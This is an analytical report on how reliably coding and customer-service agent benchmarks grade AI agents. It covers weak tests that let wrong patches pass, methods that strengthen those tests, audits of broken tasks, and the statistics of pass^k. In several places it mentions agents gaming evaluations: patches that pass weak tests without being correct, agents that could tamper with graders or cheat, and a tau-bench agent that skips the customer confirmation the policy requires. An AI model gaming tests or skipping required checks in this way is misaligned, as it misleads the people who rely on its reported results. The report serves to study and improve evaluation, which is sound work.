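METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection, which assumes that the tests never fail a patch a maintainer would merge. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%). That looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

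Much of the difference comes from how OpenAI and METR chose their tasks. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble solving, and the flawed ones make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, caution that the audit's sample was not representative. METR's 27 tasks were not representative either; they came from a pilot and a later check, and covered only three projects.

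OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests or descriptions could make a correct solution fail, while METR counted only those where the tests had actually rejected a patch worth merging. If an agent fails an unfair task with a patch that was wrong anyway, the task is included in OpenAI's count but not in METR's.

METR's reviewers also required much more than a working patch, and accepted only about 39% of the patches that passed the tests. If they were equally strict with the patches that failed, accepting one would suggest that two or three worked, or about 10% of the 27 tasks. Even without this adjustment, the 95% confidence interval around 3.7% extends to about 19% because there were so few tasks.

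The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither measures the share of correct patches that SWE-bench rejects. METR's main result hardly changes when METR corrects for the 3.7%. The same assumption would be riskier for the newest models, because a model that solves nearly every fair task fails mostly on unfair ones.

### Writing tests to catch wrong patches

A false pass happens when nobody thought to test for the mistake that a patch makes. Adversarial strengthening is a way to find such mistakes and add tests for them:

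1. Find wrong patches that pass the existing tests. They can come from agents' old submissions, or a language model can make them by planting a subtle mistake in the gold patch.
2. Write new tests that these patches fail.
3. Run the new tests on the gold patch, and repair or discard any that it fails.
4. Regrade old submissions with the enlarged set of tests.

One task was to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a charting library, handle missing data. The original test used data with values missing from both *x* and *y*. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but stopped with an error if values were missing only from *x*. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) added a test for that case. The gold patch passes the new test, and the IBM agent's patch fails it.

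The tool UTBoost has GPT-4o write new tests and flags a task if an agent's patch and the gold patch give different results. Two of the researchers then decide whether the original tests were at fault. The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. They also found a bug in SWE-bench's grader, which reads test results from a log and sometimes treated a line of description as the name of a test. The better tests and the repaired grader exposed 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes. The top score fell only from 55.0% to 53.6%.

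To check whether a patch has broken anything, SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, not the project's whole test suite. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the developers' tests on 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

They then built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write tests meant to make an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It produced such tests for 260 of the 877 patches. They inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide on the other 51. Combining these results with the broken patches from the first step, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the three agents' scores by about six points on average.

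The largest study of SWE-bench Verified, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), regraded the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. GPT-5 was shown the gold patch and wrote new tests, then added more for any lines near the fix that the tests didn't cover. Next, it planted mistakes in the gold patch. For instance, one task requires a file reader to accept commands in upper or lower case. The gold patch accepts the keyword `NO` in any mix of upper and lower case, but a version with a planted mistake accepts only `NO` and `no`. The existing tests don't include `No`, so the faulty version passes.

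A majority vote of three language-model judgments determines whether each altered patch behaves differently from the original. GPT-5 then writes a test to catch any wrong patch that passes and loosens any test that rejects a harmless variation.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%). The average score fell by 14.6 points, and the leading agent, built by ByteDance, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Most of the decline came from asking a capable model for more tests. That first batch alone lowered the average by 10.3 points, while the planted mistakes contributed about 3.3.

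Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, also altered the gold patch and found that for 77% of tasks, at least one altered version passed all the original tests. Their tool, PROBE, then exposed faults in agents' own patches. One Django task was to change how the function `escape()` writes certain characters. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links and relies on the old format, so the gold patch updated both. An agent's patch updated only `escape()` and still passed, because no test checked a link.

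### How far scores fall

The methods produce very different results:

| Method | What it regraded | Patches rejected | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 45 agents, late 2024 | 169 | top score down 1.4 points |
| PatchDiff | 3 agents | about 11% (estimate) | down about 6 points on average |
| SWE-ABS | 30 agents, end of 2025 | 19.8% | down 14.6 points on average |
| PROBE | top 10 agents | not comparable | down 4.2% to 9.0% |
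| TestJack | 6 models on 5 benchmarks | 34.4% | 50.6% to 33.2% overall |

Stronger models write more thorough tests, which explains part of the spread in the estimates. UTBoost used GPT-4o, PatchDiff used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and SWE-ABS used GPT-5. The methods also differ in how much evidence they require to count a patch as wrong. The PatchDiff estimate is based on patches that a person judged certainly incorrect, whereas SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails its final tests.

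Unlike the others, *TestJack* examines each attempt separately. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that tests written in advance can anticipate only some of an agent's mistakes. In their method, an AI auditor reads the agent's patch, lists the task's requirements, and writes tests for those the patch might violate. The auditor keeps only tests that the gold patch passes. A second AI then reviews each test and discards any that check for something the task description doesn't require.

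One audit covered 4,487 passing trials on SWE-bench Verified and four newer benchmarks, three of them built specifically to avoid weak tests. One task called for a compressed snapshot, and the official tests checked only that the compressed data was smaller than a reference. Whenever the data was too large, the agent's code cut it off one byte short of the reference's length. The result passed, but it was no longer a valid compressed file. This is clearly a false pass, and a programmer reading the patch would spot it immediately.

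Stricter tests don't necessarily overturn the rankings. All 30 leading agents changed places under SWE-ABS, but their original scores spanned only 8.4 points, so modest differences in how many patches each agent lost were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that used the same simple scaffold and had original scores from 8% to 74%. The old and new rankings of these models had a correlation of about 0.99, and no model moved more than three places. The original tests were good enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models of nearly equal ability.

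None of these methods addresses everything METR's maintainers objected to. Better behavioural tests can catch a broken link, but not working code that is hard to maintain, so they would close only part of the 24-point gap.

### Do the new tests reject good patches?

A lower score does not show that the grading has improved, because scores fall whether the new tests catch bad patches or reject good ones. As Wu and colleagues point out, if the submissions stay the same and every test must pass, adding tests can only lower a score or leave it unchanged.

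Running each new test on the gold patch isn't enough to show that the test is valid. Yao and colleagues explain why by comparing what the task requires with everything the gold patch does. The gold patch meets the requirements, but it also reflects choices that its programmer could have made differently. A test of one of those choices passes on the gold patch but fails on a correct patch based on a different choice.

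SWE-ABS produced such a test for pytest, which crashed when displaying a certain kind of data. The gold patch fixed the crash with a function that also shortens the text to 42 characters. Although the issue included no length limit, one of the new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would reject a patch that stopped the crash but displayed 50 characters.

The gold patch is still a valuable check, because language models are poor at writing a grader without a known solution. *Veritas* (2026) reports that, on a set of agent tasks, the graders written by each of seven AI systems rejected more than half of the reference solutions. The benchmark's official graders tended to make the opposite error, accepting bad work. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that some generated graders rejected valid solutions because they enforced an unjustified rule. The AI had missed the problem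 because it tested its grader only on solutions that happened to satisfy that rule. The same mistake can happen when a gold patch is the only example of correct work.

Yu and colleagues did look for this problem in SWE-ABS. They inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with tests tied to details of the gold patch, and corrected them before reporting the main results. If those 53 tasks are left unstrengthened instead, the average drop is still 11.2 points. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues note, it is the share of tasks with a bad new test. It doesn't measure how many good patches the tests reject. Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, and the most common were logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35). None of the named categories was for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected.

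A more direct check came in November 2026, when Shen, Zhang and Wang examined 90 agent-written Django patches in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* All 90 had passed the original tests, but SWE-ABS's strengthened tests had rejected 60. They wrote rules, had AI agents apply them, and divided the patches among themselves for checking. Eight of the 60 rejections were wrong. In seven, the new test required something the issue never specified, such as a particular function name or message, and in the eighth the test was broken. The researchers also found three bad patches among the 30 that SWE-ABS had accepted.

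Shen and colleagues upheld the remaining 52 rejections because the patch differed from the gold patch in a way that affects the program's behaviour. A Claude Opus 5.5 model then judged whether the issue required that behaviour, and found that it clearly did in 6 cases, did not in 32 and was unclear in 14. Shen and colleagues want a person to redo these judgements, and the sample covers only one project. If the sample were typical, between 10% and 87% of SWE-ABS's rejections would stand, depending on how strictly one reads the issues, and the average drop of 14.6 points would shrink to between 1.5 and 12.6.

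That range is wide because GitHub issues omit many details about the required behavior. The issues behind the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify had the same problem. One of these patches fixed an error that occurred when saving figures in the plotting library Matplotlib, which was all the issue required. But after the agent's fix, a figure loaded from a file no longer had its canvas, the object it is drawn on, while the gold patch kept the canvas available.

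A sensible standard lies somewhere between doing only what the issue explicitly asks and matching the gold patch in every case. Under the first rule, the Django patch that broke web links would count as correct because the issue didn't mention links, yet no maintainer would accept it. The second rule is too strict. Yu and colleagues introduce SWE-ABS with a borderline example, in which the issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch also converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion, so they fail if someone has set the password as a number. A careful programmer might include it, but the request, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so calling all 25 patches incorrect seems harsh.

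Wang and colleagues' estimate of about six points is probably the safest figure for false passes on SWE-bench Verified, because it relies on errors that people confirmed. It treats nearly all the undecided cases as correct, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate is based on three agents that scored between 53% and 62%, and the rate could be quite different for current models.

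Strengthened tests that check incidental details of the official fix also favour models that remember it. Shen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the issue text for 67 Django tasks. For 38 of them, it reproduced every changed line of the official fix that wasn't already in the issue.

Later methods try to stay closer to what the task requires. PROBE rewrites code without changing its behaviour and discards new tests that fail on the rewritten code. TestJack starts from the task description and reports some ambiguous cases as faults in the description instead of failing the agent. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) addresses the opposite problem with a tool that compares the tests with what the agent was told and looks for requirements the agent had no way to know about. The same comparison could screen newly generated tests before anyone uses them to regrade an agent.

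Tests are easier to strengthen when the task begins with a full specification. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, includes this strengthening in its construction. Its tasks come with detailed written proposals. A language model removes or alters a section of the proposal, then changes the reference solution to match, so each wrong solution violates something in the original proposal. The original tests caught 61% of 1,688 such solutions, and the strengthened tests caught 96%.

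## Harder replacements: SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 3.0 and FrontierCode

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. Two other recent benchmarks are designed to stay difficult and fair. Terminal-Bench's organisers keep repairing and replacing its tasks, and FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them.

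### What SWE-bench Pro changed

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, set out to fix two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified: many of its tasks were trivial, and models had probably seen them. They counted 161 of its 500 tasks that need a change of only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro leaves out such small edits. Its reference solutions change 107 lines across four files on average, and they include new features as well as bug fixes. The 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories and fall into three sets:

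- a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, which anyone can download
- a held-out set of 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories, which Scale keeps private
- a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale bought from startups, for which it publishes scores but not code

The commercial set is well protected against contamination because its code is private. The repositories in the public set all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to keep the code out of the training data of commercial models, but a licence is only a legal deterrent, and anyone can copy the code from GitHub.

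Larger changes also leave a programmer more choices, so tests written for one solution are more likely to reject another that works. To prevent this, people rewrote each task description, adding a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on particular names, the names of the functions and classes to create. One task asks the agent to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up a book in Google Books when Amazon has no match. The requirements include the name of the function that must do this, `stage_from_google_books`, which is the kind of detail missing from SWE-bench Verified's pylint task.

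GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues blame the lower score on tests that reject valid solutions, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, which must explain some of the gap.

Making tasks fair in this way also makes them less like ordinary work, where requests are often vague. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page criticises older benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues. SWE-bench Pro keeps such issues but clarifies most of what was ambiguous in them.

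### From 23.3% to 80.3%, and the audit

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the pass rate of leading models on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure exaggerates the rise. It matches the score Deng and colleagues give for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a $2 cost limit, but in their main results GPT-5 scored 41.8% at high effort. From that score, the gain is 38.5 points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

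The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the audit to July 8, 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had audited only tasks that its o3 model struggled with. This time it started from all 731 public tasks:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
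2. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. After several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
3. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the description, tests and gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

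OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds: overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, low-coverage tests and misleading descriptions. The first two are what it had called too-narrow and too-broad tests in SWE-bench Verified, and Scale's rewriting was supposed to remove both. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. Misleading descriptions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

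Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the count may be too low. But the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already flagged, which may have made them more likely to find fault and so raised the count. Still, the two reviews' results are close enough that OpenAI's estimate of about 30% seems reasonable.

### How a model can pass a broken task

A score of 80.3% is 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model that passed every sound task would also have to pass 56 broken ones to reach that score. Those 56 tasks account for 7.7 percentage points. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it would have to pass 105. Both numbers are minimums, because a model that failed some sound tasks would have to pass more broken ones. For example, a model that passed 90% of the 531 sound tasks would have to pass 109 of the 200 broken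 ones.

Low-coverage tests explain much of this, because they make a task easier to pass. The agent-assisted review found them in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers chose them as the most common issue for about 69 (9.4%).

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Fewest passes that came from broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
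| Passes left to explain | 26 | 36 |

Excluding tasks with low-coverage tests, the reviews found 170 and 180 broken tasks, so most of their disagreement is about how thorough a test should be.

The other 26 to 36 passes could come from skilled guesses about what the tests check or from memory of the original fix, as on SWE-bench Verified. Guessing is harder when the task description is misleading, because an agent that follows it should fail. The agent might still notice that the surrounding code contradicts the description.

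OpenAI's audit examined the tasks, so it doesn't settle how much memorization contributed to the scores. Comparing scores on the public and held-out sets could help. Scale built both sets the same way from different repositories, so they probably have similar shares of broken tasks. Guesswork and weak tests should therefore raise both scores by about the same amount, while memorization of the public tasks should raise only the public score. If a model scored 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the held-out ones, contamination would be the most likely explanation, and a difference in difficulty would be the main alternative.

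The commercial set is less useful for this. GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7% on it, against 25.9% or 41.8% on the public set, depending on the cost limit, but startup code may simply be harder to work with because it is less well documented and follows unfamiliar conventions.

### Terminal-Bench: repairing the benchmark as it goes

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task to complete. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that introduced version 2.0, reports scores below 65% for the leading agents on its 89 tasks. The organisers later fixed 28 of those tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, outside software had changed since they built the tasks, time and computing limits were too tight, or the instructions didn't match the tests. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 87.4% on the repaired version.

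The team released Terminal-Bench 3.0 in July 2026 with 74 new tasks. These go well beyond ordinary programming, and an agent may have to produce a database, a chip design, a formal proof or a musical score. When the agent finishes, the system copies its files out of the container (an isolated computing environment) where it worked and checks them in a separate container. This prevents the agent from tampering with the grader and lets the organisers regrade old work after they correct a test.

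Before accepting a task, reviewers run a reference solution, a leading agent and an agent that tries to cheat. Subject experts then compare the instructions with the tests. Agents may use the internet during a trial. The organisers simply tell them not to look for solutions, and call this approach "surprisingly effective".

The best agents at release were GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%. With only 74 tasks, that difference is far too small to rank them.

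Version 4.0, released in August, fixed 19 tasks and set an eight-hour limit for all of them, because some agents had been failing for lack of time. It removed eight others: two that every current model solved in all five trials, two that models refused to do, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems. Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to the benchmark, says one of its reviewers had found some of the faults before 3.0 came out, but the fixes only arrived with 4.0.

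In September 2026, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* listed GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% on version 4 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led version 3.0 with 34.4%, scored 37.3% on version 4. Most of the rise in the top score therefore came from newer models rather than from the longer time limit and repaired tasks.

Frequent changes make scores harder to compare over time. Removing a task that every model passes lowers every model's score. An agent that passes 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%. If two tasks it always passes are removed, it scores 23 out of 72, or 31.9%, with no change in ability. Terminal-Bench handles this with version numbers. A change in the first number means agents must run again, a change in the second means the organisers only need to regrade, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

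### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition sells Devin, a coding agent, and trains its own coding models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for projects they maintain. METR had found that maintainers rejected many patches that passed SWE-bench's tests, and FrontierCode addresses this problem.

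Each task has its own list of grading criteria, and some of them are blockers, meaning faults that would stop a maintainer from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. The grader uses several methods:

- Hidden tests check that the patch works. For open-ended tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording the agent chose, so that a good solution doesn't fail over a function name.
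- The agent's own tests run on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.
- Automatic checks look for changes to files that the agent had no reason to touch.
- A language model judges qualities such as style and design.

In one task, the agent must create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. The patch still fails a blocker because if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line would go there. A maintainer could well object to this, but it would take one review comment to fix. Scoring the patch zero, the same as one that doesn't work at all, is a harsh measure of the agent's usefulness.

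The people who write each task also try to break its grading. They write a lazy or incorrect solution that might pass and a valid alternative that might fail, then correct the criteria if either is graded wrongly. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement, but they give that figure both for false passes compared with SWE-bench Pro and for all grading errors compared with leading benchmarks generally, so it is hard to know how much to rely on it.

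Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, uses larger tasks from more repositories and has 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria now test thoroughness. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at release with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

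The share of patches a maintainer would merge is at least as high as these scores and usually higher. For example, an agent that clears every blocker on 60% of tasks and earns three-quarters of the available marks on those tasks would score 45%.

### The case for difficulty

Harder tasks do separate models that looked alike. SWE-2 is a model that Cognition trained from Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Cognition published scores for both on the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench, and later did the same for FrontierCode:

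| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% | 44.2% | 17.7% |

SWE-2 appears slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it solves fewer than half as many tasks on version 4. A company with difficult work could be badly disappointed if it chose SWE-2 based on the older scores and the lower price. Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain the gap, because it also appears on FrontierCode 2.0, which has different developers and grades patches differently.

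The FrontierCode scores also bear on whether the benchmark favours Cognition's own product, SWE-2. When Cognition moved to version 2.0, SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models. Kimi K3 lost 26.5 points and SWE-2 lost 26.1, so whatever SWE-2 gained from its extra training carried over to the new tasks, which is evidence against Cognition having tuned it to the older version. Cognition also published this unflattering result, which counts in its favour.

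### The case against

A task can be hard because it is broken, and selecting tasks that models fail raises the share of broken ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate tasks are broken and impossible to solve, and that the best models solve 80% of the other 90. A benchmark builder who keeps only the tasks that the models fail will have 10 broken tasks and 18 fair ones, so 36% of the benchmark is broken. If the models solve 95% of the fair tasks instead, the broken share rises to 69%. It keeps growing as models improve unless people check the tasks more carefully.

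SWE-bench Pro selected tasks for the size of the change instead of for model failure, but large changes are risky too because their descriptions can leave out more. The share of tasks that needed attention was similar in all three releases with an available count: about 30% in SWE-bench Pro, 28 of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and at least 19 of 74 in Terminal-Bench 3.0. The definitions differ, and a test that occasionally fails for no reason is a smaller fault than one that requires a function name the task description doesn't give. Still, each of these benchmarks had gone through human review before release, so a buyer should expect a new one to have faults too.

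Difficulty also doesn't make a task resemble real work. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task asks for a program that decides whether two networks have the same structure. The program must run at least 5,000 times faster than NetworkX, a standard library for this work. The instructions specify which features to include and which to leave out, and describe the hidden checks. Cognition cites the task as a test of raw intelligence that leaves the agent nothing to infer, whereas real users give short instructions and expect the agent to work out the rest. Cognition is promoting a rival benchmark, but it is right about this task.

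FrontierCode's short, informal requests are closer to what a coding agent receives in practice. Its tasks are still unusually difficult, and they come from well-run open-source projects whose maintainers have firm views on style. A company whose requests are mostly small fixes could get much better results than 49% from the same agent. The company also wouldn't learn from that score how often the agent fails at easy jobs. Terminal-Bench removes tasks that every model solves five times out of five, since they no longer separate models. A deployer would have good reason to keep those tasks and run each a thousand times to find out whether the agent fails once in a hundred attempts or never.

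*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of its index of general capability, so leading on hard benchmarks was not enough to do this organisation's work acceptably.

### Private, refreshed and expert-written tasks

Benchmark builders have three main ways to keep tasks hard and uncontaminated, and they often combine them. FrontierCode's tasks, for instance, are both private and written by experts.

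| Approach | Main cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | buying or licensing code | published scores and any sample tasks |
| Refreshed tasks | repairing tasks and running agents again | the tasks, tests and fixes, if the builders publish them |
| Expert-written tasks | specialists' time | the experts' credentials, and their tasks if public |

Benchmarks built on private code can be very small because the code is expensive. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on work such as billing and tax calculations in codebases licensed from companies. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8% over eight trials at each of ten tasks. If it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 30 points, and running more trials per task wouldn't reduce it. Outsiders also can't judge whether the ten tasks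 are fair.

Each update to a public benchmark's tasks costs money. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* page puts one run on Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks at about $1,300 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and $9,600 for a model that used far more tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI help pay for the leaderboard. These companies have an interest in the results, but the organisers publish the tasks and the discussion of each reported fault, so a competitor could spot favouritism. Publishing the tasks also lets developers train on them.

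Specialists' time is the main expense of a benchmark like FrontierCode. At more than 40 hours per task, its first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Terminal-Bench-Science also relies on scientists, with 70 tasks drawn from their own research. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completes 30% of them. Those tasks are public, while Cognition keeps FrontierCode's private to avoid contamination but lets model developers run the evaluation. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page has the label "Not enough info", while its page on SWE-bench Verified has the label "Flawed". Outsiders can be more confident that SWE-bench Verified is faulty than that FrontierCode is sound, because they can inspect only SWE-bench Verified.

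OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public, and anyone who doubts the audit's findings can read the same tasks. Scale's split between public and private tasks is therefore worth copying, even though many of the tasks were broken. If a builder makes all the tasks in the same way, publishes a random sample and keeps the rest private, outsiders can use the faults in the sample to estimate how many the private tasks contain. A gap between the public and private scores would then suggest contamination. FrontierCode could do this by publishing a few dozen of its tasks.

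## tau-bench and the difference between succeeding once and succeeding every time

The coding benchmarks above mainly report how often an agent succeeds on one attempt. tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, also measures how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. Sierra, a company that builds such agents, introduced it in *τ-bench* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed 61% of a shop's customer requests on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same request eight times out of eight, called pass^8, was about 25%. Many later benchmarks have adopted this metric, which is easy to misread.

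### How tau-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, the published version of the paper, describe two settings. The retail setting has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The airline setting has 50 tasks, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. Each task has four parts:

- **A simulated customer.** GPT-4 plays the customer, following written instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent never sees these instructions.
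- **A policy document.** The agent receives the company's rules, such as how many free bags each type of passenger gets.
- **Tools.** The agent uses them to look up and change records. Some tools enforce the policy, but others leave that to the agent. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, will cancel a ticket even when the policy forbids it.
- **A grader.** When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the one correct final state. It also checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task requires, such as a price.

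This kind of grading works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so the instructions have to specify what the customer would choose whenever there is a choice. To find ambiguities, the researchers ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never completed.

Both policies require an explicit "yes" from the customer before the agent changes any record. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can skip this step and still pass, because only the end result counts.

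The tau-bench paper also tests the effect of removing the policy document. GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. Most of the retail rules are close to common sense, so a good retail score is weak evidence that an agent can follow unusual rules.

### One booking

In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly from New York to Seattle on May 20. Her instructions are to fly economy, leave no earlier than 11 a.m. and take the cheapest option. She has three bags and doesn't want insurance. She wants to pay with her two travel certificates, but if the airline accepts only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. She gives the agent only the information it asks for.

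GPT-4o completed the task as follows:

1. It asked for her user ID and the details of the trip, then looked up her profile. She is a gold member with certificates worth $250 and $100.
2. It found two direct flights, leaving at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. She said both were too early.
3. It searched for flights with one stop and offered two routes through Atlanta, one leaving at 7 p.m. for $255 and one at 6 p.m. for $261. She chose the cheaper one.
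4. She asked to use both certificates. The policy allows one per reservation, so the agent proposed the $250 certificate and $5 on the card, and she agreed.
5. It made the booking with three free checked bags, the allowance for a gold member in economy.

The trial passed because the flights, payments and bags matched the correct final state. But the agent had never asked the simulated customer how many bags she had. It listed her full allowance in its summary, she confirmed it, and the number happened to be right. If she had been travelling with two bags and hadn't noticed the mistake, the same behaviour would have failed. The trial would also have failed if she had ignored her instructions and chosen the $261 route, although the agent would have done nothing wrong.

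Small differences like these can change the result from one trial to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two trials of the same model on the same SWE-bench Verified task. The trials produced identical text for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. The researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero. This should make every run identical, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences.

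### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent completes a certain task with probability *p* on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark reports the average of these values over its tasks. When *k* is 1, both are the same as single-trial success.

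Evaluators don't know *p*, so they run *n* trials of each task and count the successes, *c*. Yao and colleagues give these estimates, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials out of *n*:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The second formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* trials that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain no failures, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, any group of four must include a success.

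Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. The calculation amounts to drawing the four trials with replacement, so the same success can count more than once. With an observed success rate of 75%, it gives an estimate of 32%.

A small example shows the bias. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, its true pass^2 is 25%. An evaluator who runs two trials sees two successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and none a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 100%, 25% and 0% for these outcomes, which averages to 37.5%. The correct formula gives 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages to the true 25%.

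An estimate that is right on average can still be far off for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which the formula gives a pass^8 of 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, its true pass^8 is 17%, but 10 trials can only produce estimates of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Averaging over many tasks reduces this error.

The formulas also assume that one trial can't affect the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this holds only when earlier attempts leave nothing behind for later ones. A benchmark can restore its database after each trial, but a shop can't undo a wrong refund that way.

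### pass^k is not the average score raised to a power

Two agents that each succeed on 80% of trials can have very different pass^8 scores. If one always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the others, its pass^8 is 80%. If the other has an 80% chance of completing each task on every trial, its pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%. Any agent that averages 80% has a pass^8 from 17% to 80%, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks.

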